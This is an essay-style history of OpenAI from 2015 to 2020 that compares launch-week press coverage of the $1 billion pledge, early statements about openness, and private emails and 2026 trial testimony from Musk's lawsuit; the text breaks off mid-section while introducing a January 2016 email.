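# OpenAI's early years (2015–2020) in the press of the time and in later accounts

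## OpenAI from 2015 to 2020, and how to compare accounts written at different times

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco, and reporters covered it from its first day. After ChatGPT's release, a much larger number of articles, books and court filings revisited those early years. The later accounts differ in places from the early reporting. Some differences come from documents that no reporter could have seen at the time, and others from writers who already knew how things had turned out.

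Four of the founders matter most. Sam Altman was running Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches startups. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, co-chaired OpenAI's board with Altman. Greg Brockman, who had been chief technology officer at the payments company Stripe, took the same job at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever came from Google to direct research.

- December 2015: The founders announce OpenAI as a nonprofit, with $1 billion in pledges.
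- April 2016: OpenAI releases Gym, free software for training and comparing AI programs.
- August 2017: An OpenAI program beats top professionals at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2.
- Autumn 2017: The founders negotiate over a for-profit company and fail to agree on who would control it.
- February 2018: Musk leaves the board.
- April 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter, a statement of principles.
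- June 2018: Its researchers publish GPT, the first of a line of language models, programs that learn to predict text.
- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2 and holds back the full version, citing the risk of misuse.
- March 2019: It announces OpenAI LP, a partnership that can take investors' money under the nonprofit's control.
- July 2019: Microsoft invests $1 billion.
- November 2019: OpenAI releases the full GPT-2.
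- February 2020: *MIT Technology Review* publishes a long investigative profile by Karen Hao.
- June 2020: OpenAI announces its first commercial product, which gives outside programmers access to the much larger GPT-3.
- December 2020: Dario Amodei, the vice-president of research, leaves.

### Three bodies of material

A contemporaneous account is a report published close to an event by someone who did not know what would follow. It is valuable mainly because hindsight has not shaped it. A news story from March 2019 shows what an outsider could find out that week, what struck the reporter as odd, and what the reporter accepted without comment. The weakness of these accounts is limited access. A reporter on deadline may have only a press release, an interview and a comment from a rival, so if the company leaves something out, the story usually does too. When the early press doesn't mention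 something, it is therefore hard to tell whether reporters didn't know about it or knew and thought it dull.

Most retrospective accounts of OpenAI's early years were written after November 2022. Their writers have more time and more documents, can talk to sources who have left the company, and can follow a decision to its consequences. But these accounts compress events and depend on years-old memories, held by people whose interests have since changed. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI*, a detailed online chronology, places the organisation's change to a for-profit model in its summaries of both 2019 and 2023. The timeline warns readers that it includes well-documented events more often than others, a caution that applies to most histories of the company.

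The third body of sources consists of private emails, text messages, journals and internal papers that people wrote at the time and that became public only years later. Like early news reports, they come from people who did not know how events would turn out, but they were never meant for the public. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years. In the same message he promised that OpenAI would solve the problem of adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a program misreads them, by the end of August. Neither happened on schedule. A founder writing a memoir today would probably not volunteer those lines, which is a good reason to value them as evidence of what Sutskever expected.

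Private papers can also mislead, because colleagues write to persuade, recruit and bargain. They are incomplete too, because colleagues discuss some matters in conversations that leave no email record. On 21 July 2017, during an exchange about OpenAI's future form, Musk ended a message by proposing to talk at the weekend.

Courtroom testimony about OpenAI's early years is easy to misclassify. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) quotes Altman telling jurors in May 2026 that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work a person can). He was a defendant describing 2015 more than ten years later, so his testimony is a retrospective account. The 2015 emails that lawyers showed jurors at the same trial belong to the private record.

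### How the private record came out

Most of the published correspondence came out because Musk sued OpenAI. He first filed in a California state court on 29 February 2024, withdrew the case that summer, and filed again in federal court on 5 August. OpenAI replied to the first suit in March by publishing several old emails on its website. In November Musk's lawyers attached a larger batch to a court filing. On 13 December 2024 OpenAI (2024) published a second post, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, with its own timeline and more emails and texts, some passages of which it had blacked out.

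The trial brought out another record of the early years, a journal Brockman had kept at the time, which Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, obtained. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Molo pressed Brockman on an entry that called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and ran for three weeks. A notice from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026), offered the public live audio from 4 May. Musk had finished his three days of testimony by then, so anyone who was not in the building depends on transcripts and reporters for what he said.

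The parties, then, chose much of what the public can now read, and they chose it to win an argument. In the December post, for example, OpenAI states that the lab started as a nonprofit "which Elon questioned", and quotes Musk writing on 20 November 2015 that "the structure doesn't seem optimal". After an ellipsis, the quotation continues with his suggestion of an ordinary company "with a parallel nonprofit". The full email appears further down the same page. In the omitted sentence, Musk complains that Y Combinator stock combined with a salary from the nonprofit "muddies the alignment of incentives". Musk did propose a company, as OpenAI maintains, but his stated objection was to a particular pay arrangement, while the shortened quotation reads more like a doubt about nonprofits in general.

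Musk's side used texts from the same year to support the opposite conclusion. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes texts in which Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years and Musk answered that governance was "critical", since he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit. Musk's lawyers presented this as the condition attached to his donations, which eventually totaled $38 million. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations were not specific enough to create a charitable trust in law. With this much correspondence, each side could support its case by selecting from genuine messages, so it is sensible to read each message in full and note who published it.

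### What the jury decided in May 2026

On 18 May 2026, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for breach of charitable trust, alleging that they had diverted money given for a charitable purpose, and for unjust enrichment. The statute of limitations, the legal deadline for such suits, was three years according to Fortune (2026). Counting back from the federal filing, that period began in August 2021.

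At trial, the parties disputed when the time limit for suing began to run. OpenAI argued that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit dated from 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or that he had not known of it, until a Microsoft investment in 2023 removed the caps on investors' profits. Daily Journal explains that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to decide the question before trial because it depended on disputed facts.

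The jury was advisory, so the judge made the decision. She immediately adopted the verdict, citing "a substantial amount of evidence", and dismissed the claims orally, including one that Microsoft had aided the breach. She promised a short written ruling.

The verdict settles very little about the history. Jurors answered two of the eight questions on the verdict form, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026), and did not reach the question of whether anyone had breached a trust. Even so, the MLex notice opens by describing a verdict that the defendants "did not breach" a trust, and the first sentence of the Law360 report says the jury cleared them of the allegation. Both reports explain further on that the claim was brought too late. A later writer who copies only the opening lines will wrongly report that the jury found no breach.

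The two sides immediately disagreed about what the verdict meant. William Savitt, for OpenAI, called the decision "substantive", while Musk called it a "calendar technicality". Molo correctly pointed out that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". But as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) puts it, the verdict implies that jurors thought Musk had noticed the actions he complained of more than three years before suing. That counts against his claim that he recognised a betrayal only in late 2022. However, Musk sat on the board until 2018 and was still advising OpenAI's leaders on fundraising that December, so his knowledge is a poor measure of what newspaper readers could have known.

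Musk said that day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Advisory juries are rare, and their verdicts technically have "no standing" with a reviewing court, the Northwestern University law professor Shari Diamond told Bloomberg Law for *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). The appeal judges would review Gonzalez Rogers's ruling, and the first question would again be whether Musk had sued in time.

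### What knowing the ending does

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to judge it more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one part of the study, he gave students a short passage about the war of 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage stopped before the end of the war, and Fischhoff listed four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. The other four groups were also told which outcome had occurred, but each was told a different one, so most of them were misinformed. Everyone then estimated from the passage how probable each outcome had been.

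Students who had read no ending put the chance of a British victory at 34 per cent on average, compared with 57 per cent among those who had read that the British won. The corresponding averages were 21 and 38 per cent for a Gurkha victory, 32 and 48 for a stalemate without a peace settlement, and 12 and 27 for a stalemate with one. False endings therefore raised students' estimates much as the true one did. Students' ratings of which facts in the passage mattered also varied with the ending they had read. In two further experiments, Fischhoff asked students who knew an ending to answer as if they did not, or to predict the answers of others who did not. Their answers still favoured the outcome they had read.

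With Ruth Beyth, Fischhoff ran a companion study that comes closer to the position of a founder giving an interview. *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975) describes how they asked students to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao, before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. They later asked the same students to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham pooled 122 studies in 1991 and found that the effect was small on average. It is a reason to check remembered forecasts against written records from the time, but not to dismiss every later account.

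Some hindsight is not a bias. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) that historians routinely describe events by referring to later ones, in what he called narrative sentences. His standard example is "The Thirty Years War began in 1618". The sentence is true, but nobody could have known it in 1618, because nobody knew how long the war would last. Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who records everything as it happens, and even this chronicler could not have written the sentence then.

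Histories of OpenAI often describe events in light of what happened later. In its entry for 27 April 2016, Timelines Wiki describes the release of Gym as establishing an open posture that the organisation "would gradually move away from". The release took place in 2016, but the description relies on knowledge from 2019 or later. The description may still be accurate, but it is not evidence of how people saw the release that April.

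### Three kinds of difference

Disagreements between early and late accounts are usually of three kinds. The examples use a made-up ferry company.

*New evidence* is a fact that early reporters could not get and that came out later. For example, a local paper reports in 1990 that a ferry's captain has retired for his health, and in 2010 a letter turns up in which the owners dismiss him.

A claim in a later account is *already reported* if the writer presents it as a discovery but the press printed it at the time. For example, a 2010 book might present as new the fact that a ferry once failed a safety inspection, though a newspaper had reported the failure on page three the week it happened.

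A later account *recasts* a known fact when it gives the fact a stronger or different meaning, though nothing new has come out about it to explain the change. For example, a newspaper praised a ferry's owners in 1990 for their thrift in buying a second-hand engine, and after the ferry sank, a historian called the same purchase reckless.

Sorting a case requires finding out when the fact first appeared in print and whether the later writer had any document or witness that the earlier one lacked. Many cases are mixed. For example, a newly released email may provide new proof of a claim that a reporter printed years earlier on the word of an unnamed source.

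Recasting needs the most care because it may be perfectly fair. A historian can use the wreck as evidence that a ferry's second-hand engine led to its sinking, but needs evidence dated before the sinking to claim that the owners should have seen it coming.

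## Launch-day news and the $1 billion pledge

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI in a short blog post on Friday 11 December 2015. Near the end, they named nine backers who "are donating to support OpenAI". Six were people: Altman, Brockman, Musk, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Y Combinator co-founder Jessica Livingston and the investor Peter Thiel. The other three were the cloud computing provider Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology company Infosys and YC Research, a nonprofit arm of Y Combinator. "In total, these funders have committed $1 billion", Brockman and Sutskever wrote, though they expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

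Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, copied the full text that day for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The copy's sentence about the $1 billion matches the one now on OpenAI's website, so the wording seems not to have changed since.

"Committed" describes a promise of money, not a payment, so the wording binds the backers to less than it seems to. Brockman and Sutskever gave no amount for any single backer and no date by which anyone would pay. Their caveat was about how fast the lab would spend, and it left open whether the money had arrived. A reader could reasonably conclude either that the lab had a billion dollars in the bank and would spend it slowly, or that the backers had promised to pay as the bills came in.

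### From "committed" to "donated"

The first stories appeared within minutes. Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* reported cautiously that the backers "claim to have garnered a billion dollars in private funding", but a few paragraphs later it called the money a "billion dollar seed", as if OpenAI already held it.

Musk spoke to two reporters about the sum. Jack Clark wrote for Bloomberg that the backers had committed "significant" amounts, and Musk told him, "Think of it as at least a billion." MacDailyNews' *Elon Musk forms ‘OpenAI,’ an artificial intelligence nonprofit dedicated to saving humanity* reprinted long extracts from Clark's story. In the other report, which Lifeboat Foundation's *Artificial-Intelligence Research Center Is Founded* (2015) reposted on launch day, the investors said only that they "planned to commit" $1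 billion in the long term. Musk told that reporter that everyone on the list had made a substantial commitment and that OpenAI "should be viewed as at least a billion-dollar project".

Today "think of it as" and "should be viewed as" sound like ways to avoid giving a figure, largely because readers now know how little money arrived. Both reporters printed the remarks as confirmation of the pledge, and a rich man who intended to pay might have used the same words.

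About two hours after OpenAI's announcement was due, Fortune described the $1 billion pledge as money already given. Altman had told Musk that the news would go out at 1.30 p.m. in California, in an email that came out years later in the lawsuit. Stacey Higginbotham's story, *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (2015), appeared at 3.24 p.m. California time. It said that technology giants had banded together to "invest" $1 billion, and that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of "the $1 billion donated". "Invest" was wrong because donors to a charity get no return. "Donated" was an easier mistake to make because Brockman and Sutskever had written "are donating" in one sentence and "committed" in the next, and Higginbotham combined the two.

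Other reports that weekend described the pledge in different terms. AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015) used "pledged" and quoted the caveat word for word. The Japan Times (2015) carried a Reuters report that executives "are pouring" $1 billion into the nonprofit. The Next Web reported "nearly $1 billion in funding", though nothing in the announcement explains the "nearly". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* called OpenAI a "billion-dollar nonprofit". Gizmodo's *Musk’s Plan to Save the World From Advanced AI* said the founders were "already backing" OpenAI with $1 billion, spread "over the years to come".

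On Sunday evening, SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and others spend $1B on establishing not-for-profit artificial intelligence firm* (2015) reported the pledge as money already given, saying that OpenAI "launched Friday with $1 billion in donations" from five named people. The article left Brockman and the three organisations off the list, which implied that the five had given an average of $200 million each.

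On Monday Adam Lashinsky wrote in a Fortune newsletter that the founders would "spend up to $1 billion" and increase the spending slowly. On Wednesday Higginbotham (2015) used the word "committed" again in a second Fortune article, *Here's Why Elon Musk and Everyone Else Is Betting Big on AI*, but left out the caveat.

| Report | Date (December 2015) | Wording on the money | Spending caveat | Independent or sceptical voice |
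|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular Science | 11 | "claim to have garnered" | Kept | Writer's own "so they say", about openness |
| Higginbotham, Fortune | 11 | "invest", "donated" | Kept | Writer's own criticism |
| The Next Web | 11 | "nearly $1 billion in funding" | Dropped | None |
| AFP, *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* | 12 | "pledged" | Quoted in full | None |
| MIT Technology Review | 12 | "billion-dollar nonprofit" | Dropped | Writer's mild doubt about the technology |
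| Gizmodo | 12 | "backing the initiative with" | Partly kept | Writer's mockery |
| SiliconANGLE | 13 | "spend", "donations" | Dropped | A passing "that's the theory anyway" |
| Fortune newsletter | 14 | "spend up to" | Kept | Repeats Higginbotham's criticism |
| Higginbotham, Fortune | 16 | "committed" | Dropped | An outside analyst and people from other companies |

The "donated" error appeared on the first afternoon, and Lashinsky's paraphrase on the fourth day was one of the more accurate, so the wording did not get steadily worse. Higginbotham made the error even though she included the caveat in the same sentence.

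The mistaken claim that OpenAI began with a billion dollars in donations dates from December 2015, so it was not a product of hindsight. Later writers who repeated it could have cited a launch-week story. Fortune wrote in 2019 that OpenAI had been "endowed" with $1 billion, long before ChatGPT brought new attention to the founding.

### What the sceptics doubted

Several writers that week were sceptical about matters other than the sum. Higginbotham welcomed OpenAI in her first article but questioned why everyone involved came from the technology industry. She wanted it to include people from Washington and activists who believed that biased software had already harmed their communities. Lashinsky repeated her complaint with approval.

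Gizmodo's writer attacked OpenAI's safety argument. Altman had said in a launch interview that if many people had AI systems, together they would restrain the occasional bad actor, much as the good majority of humans does now. The writer compared this to the claim that a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun, "applied to a world where guns don't even exist yet", and added that if the founders really feared superintelligent machines, the safest course would be not to build any. The piece is short and jokey, but its objection is serious, and Altman's argument depends on no single system getting far ahead of the rest.

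MIT Technology Review's doubt was about timing, and it has held up worse than any other doubt printed that week. Its reporter had spent the week in Montreal at NIPS, the main machine-learning conference, and had found little in the technical sessions to make anyone worry about humanity's future. Reaching even "toddler-like levels of intelligence" seemed to require much more progress.

Other reporters asked what the backers stood to gain. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Electronic Design's *Technologists commit $1 billion to nonprofit OpenAI*, pointed out that several of them had business interests in AI. Cade Metz discussed in Wired how Musk, Altman and their companies could benefit from the project, and treated the promise to share research partly as a way to recruit researchers whom Google and Facebook also wanted.

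Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, read the launch post in a similar way. Higginbotham's second article relayed his argument that the post could be read as a manifesto or as a job advertisement. He focused on the line "We hope this is what matters most to the best in the field" rather than on the talk of benefiting humanity. Altman told Higginbotham that OpenAI's researchers would get access to data from Tesla, and that he would try to arrange the same with Y Combinator startups. She thought such data might tempt a researcher away from Google.

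Private emails have since shown that Thompson was right about the recruiting motive. Three days before the launch, Musk sent Altman a draft of the opening paragraphs and wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". The draft already contained the line that Thompson would pick out, along with a warning that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer", which was removed before publication. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was preparing large counteroffers to the whole team, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

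In her second article, Higginbotham also checked Altman's claim that OpenAI had spoken casually to someone involved with Watson, IBM's AI system. IBM told her it had found no record of any contact, and she printed both versions. Similarly, an obvious way to check the $1 billion would have been to ask Amazon or Infosys how much it was contributing. Perhaps somebody did and got no answer, but none of the nine reports in the table gives an amount for any single backer.

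### The Bloomberg reporter who joined OpenAI

Jack Clark, who covered the launch for Bloomberg, left journalism in 2016 to work for OpenAI and later co-founded its rival Anthropic. His former Bloomberg editor recalled in Entrepreneur that Clark was obsessed with AI in 2015, when few people were thinking about it, and constantly pushed to write about it. When Clark said he was leaving for OpenAI, the editor called it a terrible idea.

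Nothing public suggests that Clark was discussing a job with OpenAI in December 2015, when it had existed for a few hours, and he reported the pledge better than most journalists did. He put "significant" in quotation marks and attributed the billion to Musk by name, so readers could see that Musk was the only source for the figure. He also identified Pieter Abbeel, the Berkeley professor who called the team "stunning", as an adviser to OpenAI.

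Clark's career suggests how small the field was. The reporters who knew the subject well enough to cover the launch properly were often the ones who found it exciting, and enthusiasm can shape a story even when the reporter has no conflict of interest. The move matters more for reading Clark's later statements about OpenAI, which he made as an employee from 2016 and as a competitor after he left.

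### Where the figure came from

On 22 November 2015 Brockman sent Musk an early draft of the launch post. Musk replied that evening that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He suggested announcing a $1 billion funding commitment and offered to cover whatever others did not provide. The public learned this more than eight years later, when OpenAI (2024) released the email in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, its first public reply to Musk's lawsuit. According to the post, Altman and Brockman had originally planned to raise $100 million.

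The new evidence shows that Musk proposed the $1 billion figure for the impression it would make, before anyone had published a list of backers. This helps to explain why no breakdown ever appeared.

The pledge was not necessarily a bluff. In the body of its post, OpenAI quoted Musk's email with gaps, one of them just after the words "$1B funding commitment". Fortune (2024) printed the fuller wording the next day, including the missing sentence, "This is real." Musk may have been overconfident, or have expected others to give more than they did, but he was telling his partners in private that the commitment was real. Describing the pledge as only a publicity stunt means ignoring that sentence.

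### What arrived

The nonprofit received $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, according to *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, late December 2024). That was about 14 per cent of the $1 billion announced. In its March post, OpenAI had put the sums at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

OpenAI also counted computing credits and discounts. According to the December figures, Amazon, which was on the list of backers and in the headline of Fortune's first story, gave $1.8 million in this form. Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses each gave $50 million or more, though neither was on the list. Cash, credits and discounts together came to roughly $240 million, less than a quarter of $1 billion. A discount is worth its stated value only to a customer who would otherwise have paid full price.

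OpenAI published these numbers during a lawsuit in which a small contribution from Musk suited its case, but Musk's testimony supports them on the size of his contribution. "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million", he told the court in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He said he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, and that he had begun to lose trust in the team around 2017. He made his last quarterly payment of $5 million in May 2017 but kept paying rent for OpenAI until 2020, according to trial coverage from The Verge reproduced by AIChief.

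The backers were still looking for money well after the launch. In a July 2017 text message, which OpenAI released with its second batch of correspondence, Brockman reported that Musk was going to Sun Valley, an annual gathering of media and technology executives, to ask someone there to donate. Outsiders had little reason to notice a gap, since spending was as modest as the caveat had led them to expect. An AP report in Newsday gives the nonprofit's 2018 expenses as $51 million, about a twentieth of the announced sum.

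### Who noticed the shortfall

TechCrunch's *The nonprofits accelerating Sam Altman’s AI vision* (February 2023) appears to be the earliest report to print a figure much smaller than $1 billion. Its reporter had read the tax filings and found that the nonprofit's assets came to "tens of millions of dollars". The story was about Musk's complaint that a charity had turned into a business, not about the 2015 pledge. Assets are an imperfect measure of donations, because a charity may spend what it receives, but the figure was still hard to reconcile with a billion-dollar gift.

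A few weeks later, in March 2023, Musk introduced a new error by tweeting that he had donated about $100 million, and Fortune (2023) printed the amount without questioning it. In May he told CNBC that the figure was "some number on the order of $50 million". That week The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reported that TechCrunch had investigated further and could trace only $15 million to him. The figure Musk later gave under oath was well above $15 million and well below both of his earlier estimates. The $100 million figure came from Musk's memory or his wish to make a point, not from the 2015 press, and it spread because ChatGPT had put OpenAI in the news.

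The shortfall is a weaker kind of new evidence than the email. Nobody could have known in December 2015 how much money would eventually arrive. But American charities must make their annual tax returns public, so a reporter could have compared the returns with the pledge for several years before 2023. The comparison came after ChatGPT mostly because someone then had a reason to make it.

In the 2015 announcement, Brockman and Sutskever gave $1 billion as the total for nine backers and did not single out Musk, but later writers also tend to attribute the whole pledge to him. In 2023 the Tribune repeated reports that he had reneged on a planned donation of $1 billion. Bloomberg, in its trial story, wrongly stated that the nonprofit had announced in 2015 that Musk would eventually donate as much as $1 billion.

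The private record partly supports this mistake. Musk had promised his partners that he would make up any shortfall, and he conceded in court that he had said he would commit up to $1 billion. If one takes the November email literally and subtracts all the cash the nonprofit received, including Musk's own, he left about $860 million unpaid. But he set no date in that email, and an informal assurance to colleagues is not a public pledge. Later writers had new evidence of Musk's private promise, and some wrongly described it as part of the public announcement.

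### What launch-day news is evidence of

Launch stories are a good record of what the founders told the public and how they worded it. Readers can also check later claims of discovery against them. Articles from 2023 or later that present commercial motives behind the nonprofit as a discovery are repeating what readers of Wired, the Wall Street Journal and Fortune could learn in the first week.

A news story written the day a pledge is announced is almost useless for judging whether the pledge is sound. The reporter can ask who has signed for how much, and by when, and can print a refusal to answer, but can't check anything else yet. The phrase "billion-dollar nonprofit" in a launch story shows only that the writer accepted the announcement.

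The coverage does show how well the founders understood the press. Musk wrote to Altman on 8 December that the opening paragraphs would be "what everyone reads and what the press mostly quotes". Of the seven reports in the table that date from that Friday, Saturday or Sunday, six quoted from the first two paragraphs of the post, and three relayed the full caveat about spending.

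## Early interviews and what "open" meant

The promises about sharing research came in the second half of OpenAI's announcement, below the lines most reporters quoted. OpenAI (2015) said that researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish papers, blog posts and code, and that "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world". Fortune (2015) reprinted the passage that afternoon, and The Next Web paraphrased it fairly, keeping the verb "encouraged".

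In later arguments about OpenAI, people used "open" to mean four things: publishing papers, releasing code, sharing patents and spreading the benefits of AI. OpenAI had committed to some of these more firmly than to others.

### Papers, code, patents and benefits

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest results at conferences and posted them online. OpenAI was therefore offering to publish papers roughly as its rivals already did. The wording "strongly encouraged" also did not require anyone to publish.

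Companies released their code less consistently, so encouragement to share code went somewhat further. Code lets outsiders rerun an experiment but doesn't give them the trained program that results, which can be expensive to recreate. Brockman and Sutskever did not mention trained programs in the announcement, and the omission mattered in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2.

They did not mention data either, which Bostrom counts as a separate kind of openness. A Reddit user asked about it when the research team took questions on the site in January 2016. According to Futurism's selection of the answers, founding researcher Wojciech Zaremba replied that OpenAI would mostly use public datasets. He said that if OpenAI came to depend on a company's private data, it would try to persuade the company to release an anonymised version, or else use less of the private data.

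The promise that patents "will be shared" has the firmest wording but may commit OpenAI to the least. A patent already makes an invention public and gives its owner the right to stop others from using it, so sharing one can only mean letting others use the invention. OpenAI gave no terms for this. It also did not promise to patent anything, and a laboratory that keeps a technique secret has no patent to share.

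The founders wrote that they aimed to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". They also stated a belief about how AI should be distributed, in a sentence that exists in two versions. The version on OpenAI's website today has "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", while the copy that Conn posted on launch day ends with "as is possible safely". Patrick Durusau (2015) copied the launch-day ending onto his blog in *Introducing OpenAI* just before midnight, and MIT Technology Review quoted it the next day.

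Somebody added the limit "safely" in the three days before the launch. In the draft that Musk sent Altman on 8 December, the lab would spread AI technology "as broadly as possible", and Altman's revision an hour later kept that phrase. Somebody later removed "safely", possibly by 17 December, when Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a long post on a widely read blog, quoted the sentence without it. An early edit by OpenAI is more likely than a change by the blogger, because his wording matches today's website exactly.

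The edit may have been only stylistic, since "as is possible safely" is clumsy English, but the statement now on the website is broader than the one OpenAI made at its launch. The journalist Brian Merchant quoted the broader version in his critical history of the company's business model for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies. A historian who relies on that version will think OpenAI retreated further than it did.

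### The "Dr. Evil" interview

Altman made a much larger promise in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy, who spoke to him and Musk for an article published on Medium at OpenAI's launch. Slate Star Codex quoted the central exchanges at length. When Levy asked whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone", rather than perhaps only by Google.

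Open-source software is software whose code anyone may inspect, change and reuse. Altman said that people who adapted OpenAI's work would not have to share their own changes. "But any of the work that we do will be available to everyone", he added. In the same interview, he said that because OpenAI was a nonprofit, its AI would be "freely owned by the world", a line that Merchant quotes.

Levy asked, "If I'm Dr. Evil and I use it, won't you be empowering me?" Musk called this an excellent question and said the founders had debated it quite a bit. Altman answered that many AI systems in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor, an argument that Gizmodo's writer mocked that weekend. He worried more about a single system far more powerful than all others, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into Dr. Evil's hands.

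When Levy raised the danger again, Altman said that after many hours of argument with Musk he was still not "a hundred percent certain". He argued that keeping technology secret had seldom made it safe. Musk thought the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Both men acknowledged that openness might be dangerous, but in the published exchanges neither suggested that OpenAI would hold anything back.

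The Slate Star Codex post took Altman at his word and responded with alarm. It described a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins if they start even. The hope had been that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes his designs before he has finished testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the AI on.

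The argument assumes that a very capable AI is difficult to control and that there will be a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to well above it so fast that nobody has time to adjust. The author accepted that if progress is slow and control is easy, the main worry is who owns the technology, and OpenAI's approach makes sense. He ended by hoping that OpenAI's leaders had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly".

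### What the researchers said

On 20 December, nine days after the launch, the website Singularity Hub published *Inside OpenAI*, Shelly Fan's (2015) interview with Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers. Fan raised a version of the same worry, asking him what would happen if OpenAI found an algorithm that could lead to superintelligence.

Karpathy compared the situation to CRISPR, a gene-editing method that could do great good or harm. Scientists had recently met in Washington to discuss its risks. If something similar came out of OpenAI's research, he said, "we'd have to talk about it". He added, "We are not obligated to share everything", and said that in that sense the company's name was "a misnomer", though the spirit of the place was to share by default.

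The Future of Life Institute reposted the interview the next day, so it reached the readers most likely to care. Karpathy claimed the right to decide case by case whether to withhold research, which is incompatible with Altman's assurance to Levy that all of the work would be available. He did not describe any plan to withhold research.

In the January session on Reddit, one user asked what OpenAI would do if openness and safety came into conflict. Brockman replied that OpenAI would put safety first if the two could not be reconciled. He said the only fixed goal was the mission of benefiting humanity and that "everything else is a tactic". For the moment, he thought, being "quite open" did the most good. He could imagine exceptions, such as an important collaboration that required OpenAI to write proprietary code for a company, but he expected them to be very rare.

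Brockman also promised that OpenAI would be transparent about any change of approach, "unless doing so seems itself unsafe!" Because of that exception, outsiders could not be sure they would hear about a change.

Answering a question about ethics on Reddit, Sutskever said that publishing papers and releasing code was the best strategy "today". He said OpenAI would be "extremely thoughtful" about how to distribute any future discovery that made it easy to build something malicious. The "Open" in OpenAI, he added, meant that "we want everyone to benefit from the fruits of AI as much as possible".

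### The mission page and the Charter

Under Sutskever's definition, OpenAI promised to share the results of its technology rather than the technology itself, and its official wording soon followed. In a post on its technical goals that June, OpenAI (2016) described its mission as building safe AI and ensuring that "AI's benefits are as widely and evenly distributed as possible". At the launch, the founders had wanted to distribute AI itself. A company can distribute the benefits of a technology without sharing the technology at all, as when a drug company sells a cheap medicine in every country but tells no one how to make it.

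OpenAI later stated the limit on its own website. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, kept a copy of the "About OpenAI" page. The copy is undated, but in it OpenAI still described itself as a nonprofit research company with a full-time staff of 60, and listed Musk among its sponsors. In one sentence, OpenAI promised, "We will not keep information private for private benefit", but said that in the long term it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns".

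Karpathy and Brockman had conceded only that OpenAI might withhold something. Now OpenAI expected to do so and was planning a procedure for it.

The Charter of April 2018 extended the expectation to publishing in general. OpenAI stated that it currently published "most of our AI research" but expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The Charter contains no commitment on code or patents, both of which OpenAI had mentioned alongside papers in 2015. OpenAI had thus publicly narrowed its promise ten months before it announced GPT-2.

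### Sutskever's email of January 2016

The most quoted statement about OpenAI's openness was private for eight years. On 2 January 2016, an acquaintance whose name is blacked out in the released copy congratulated Musk on landing a Falcon 9 rocket. The acquaintance also warned that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and might well increase the danger, and linked to the Slate Star Codex post. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman.

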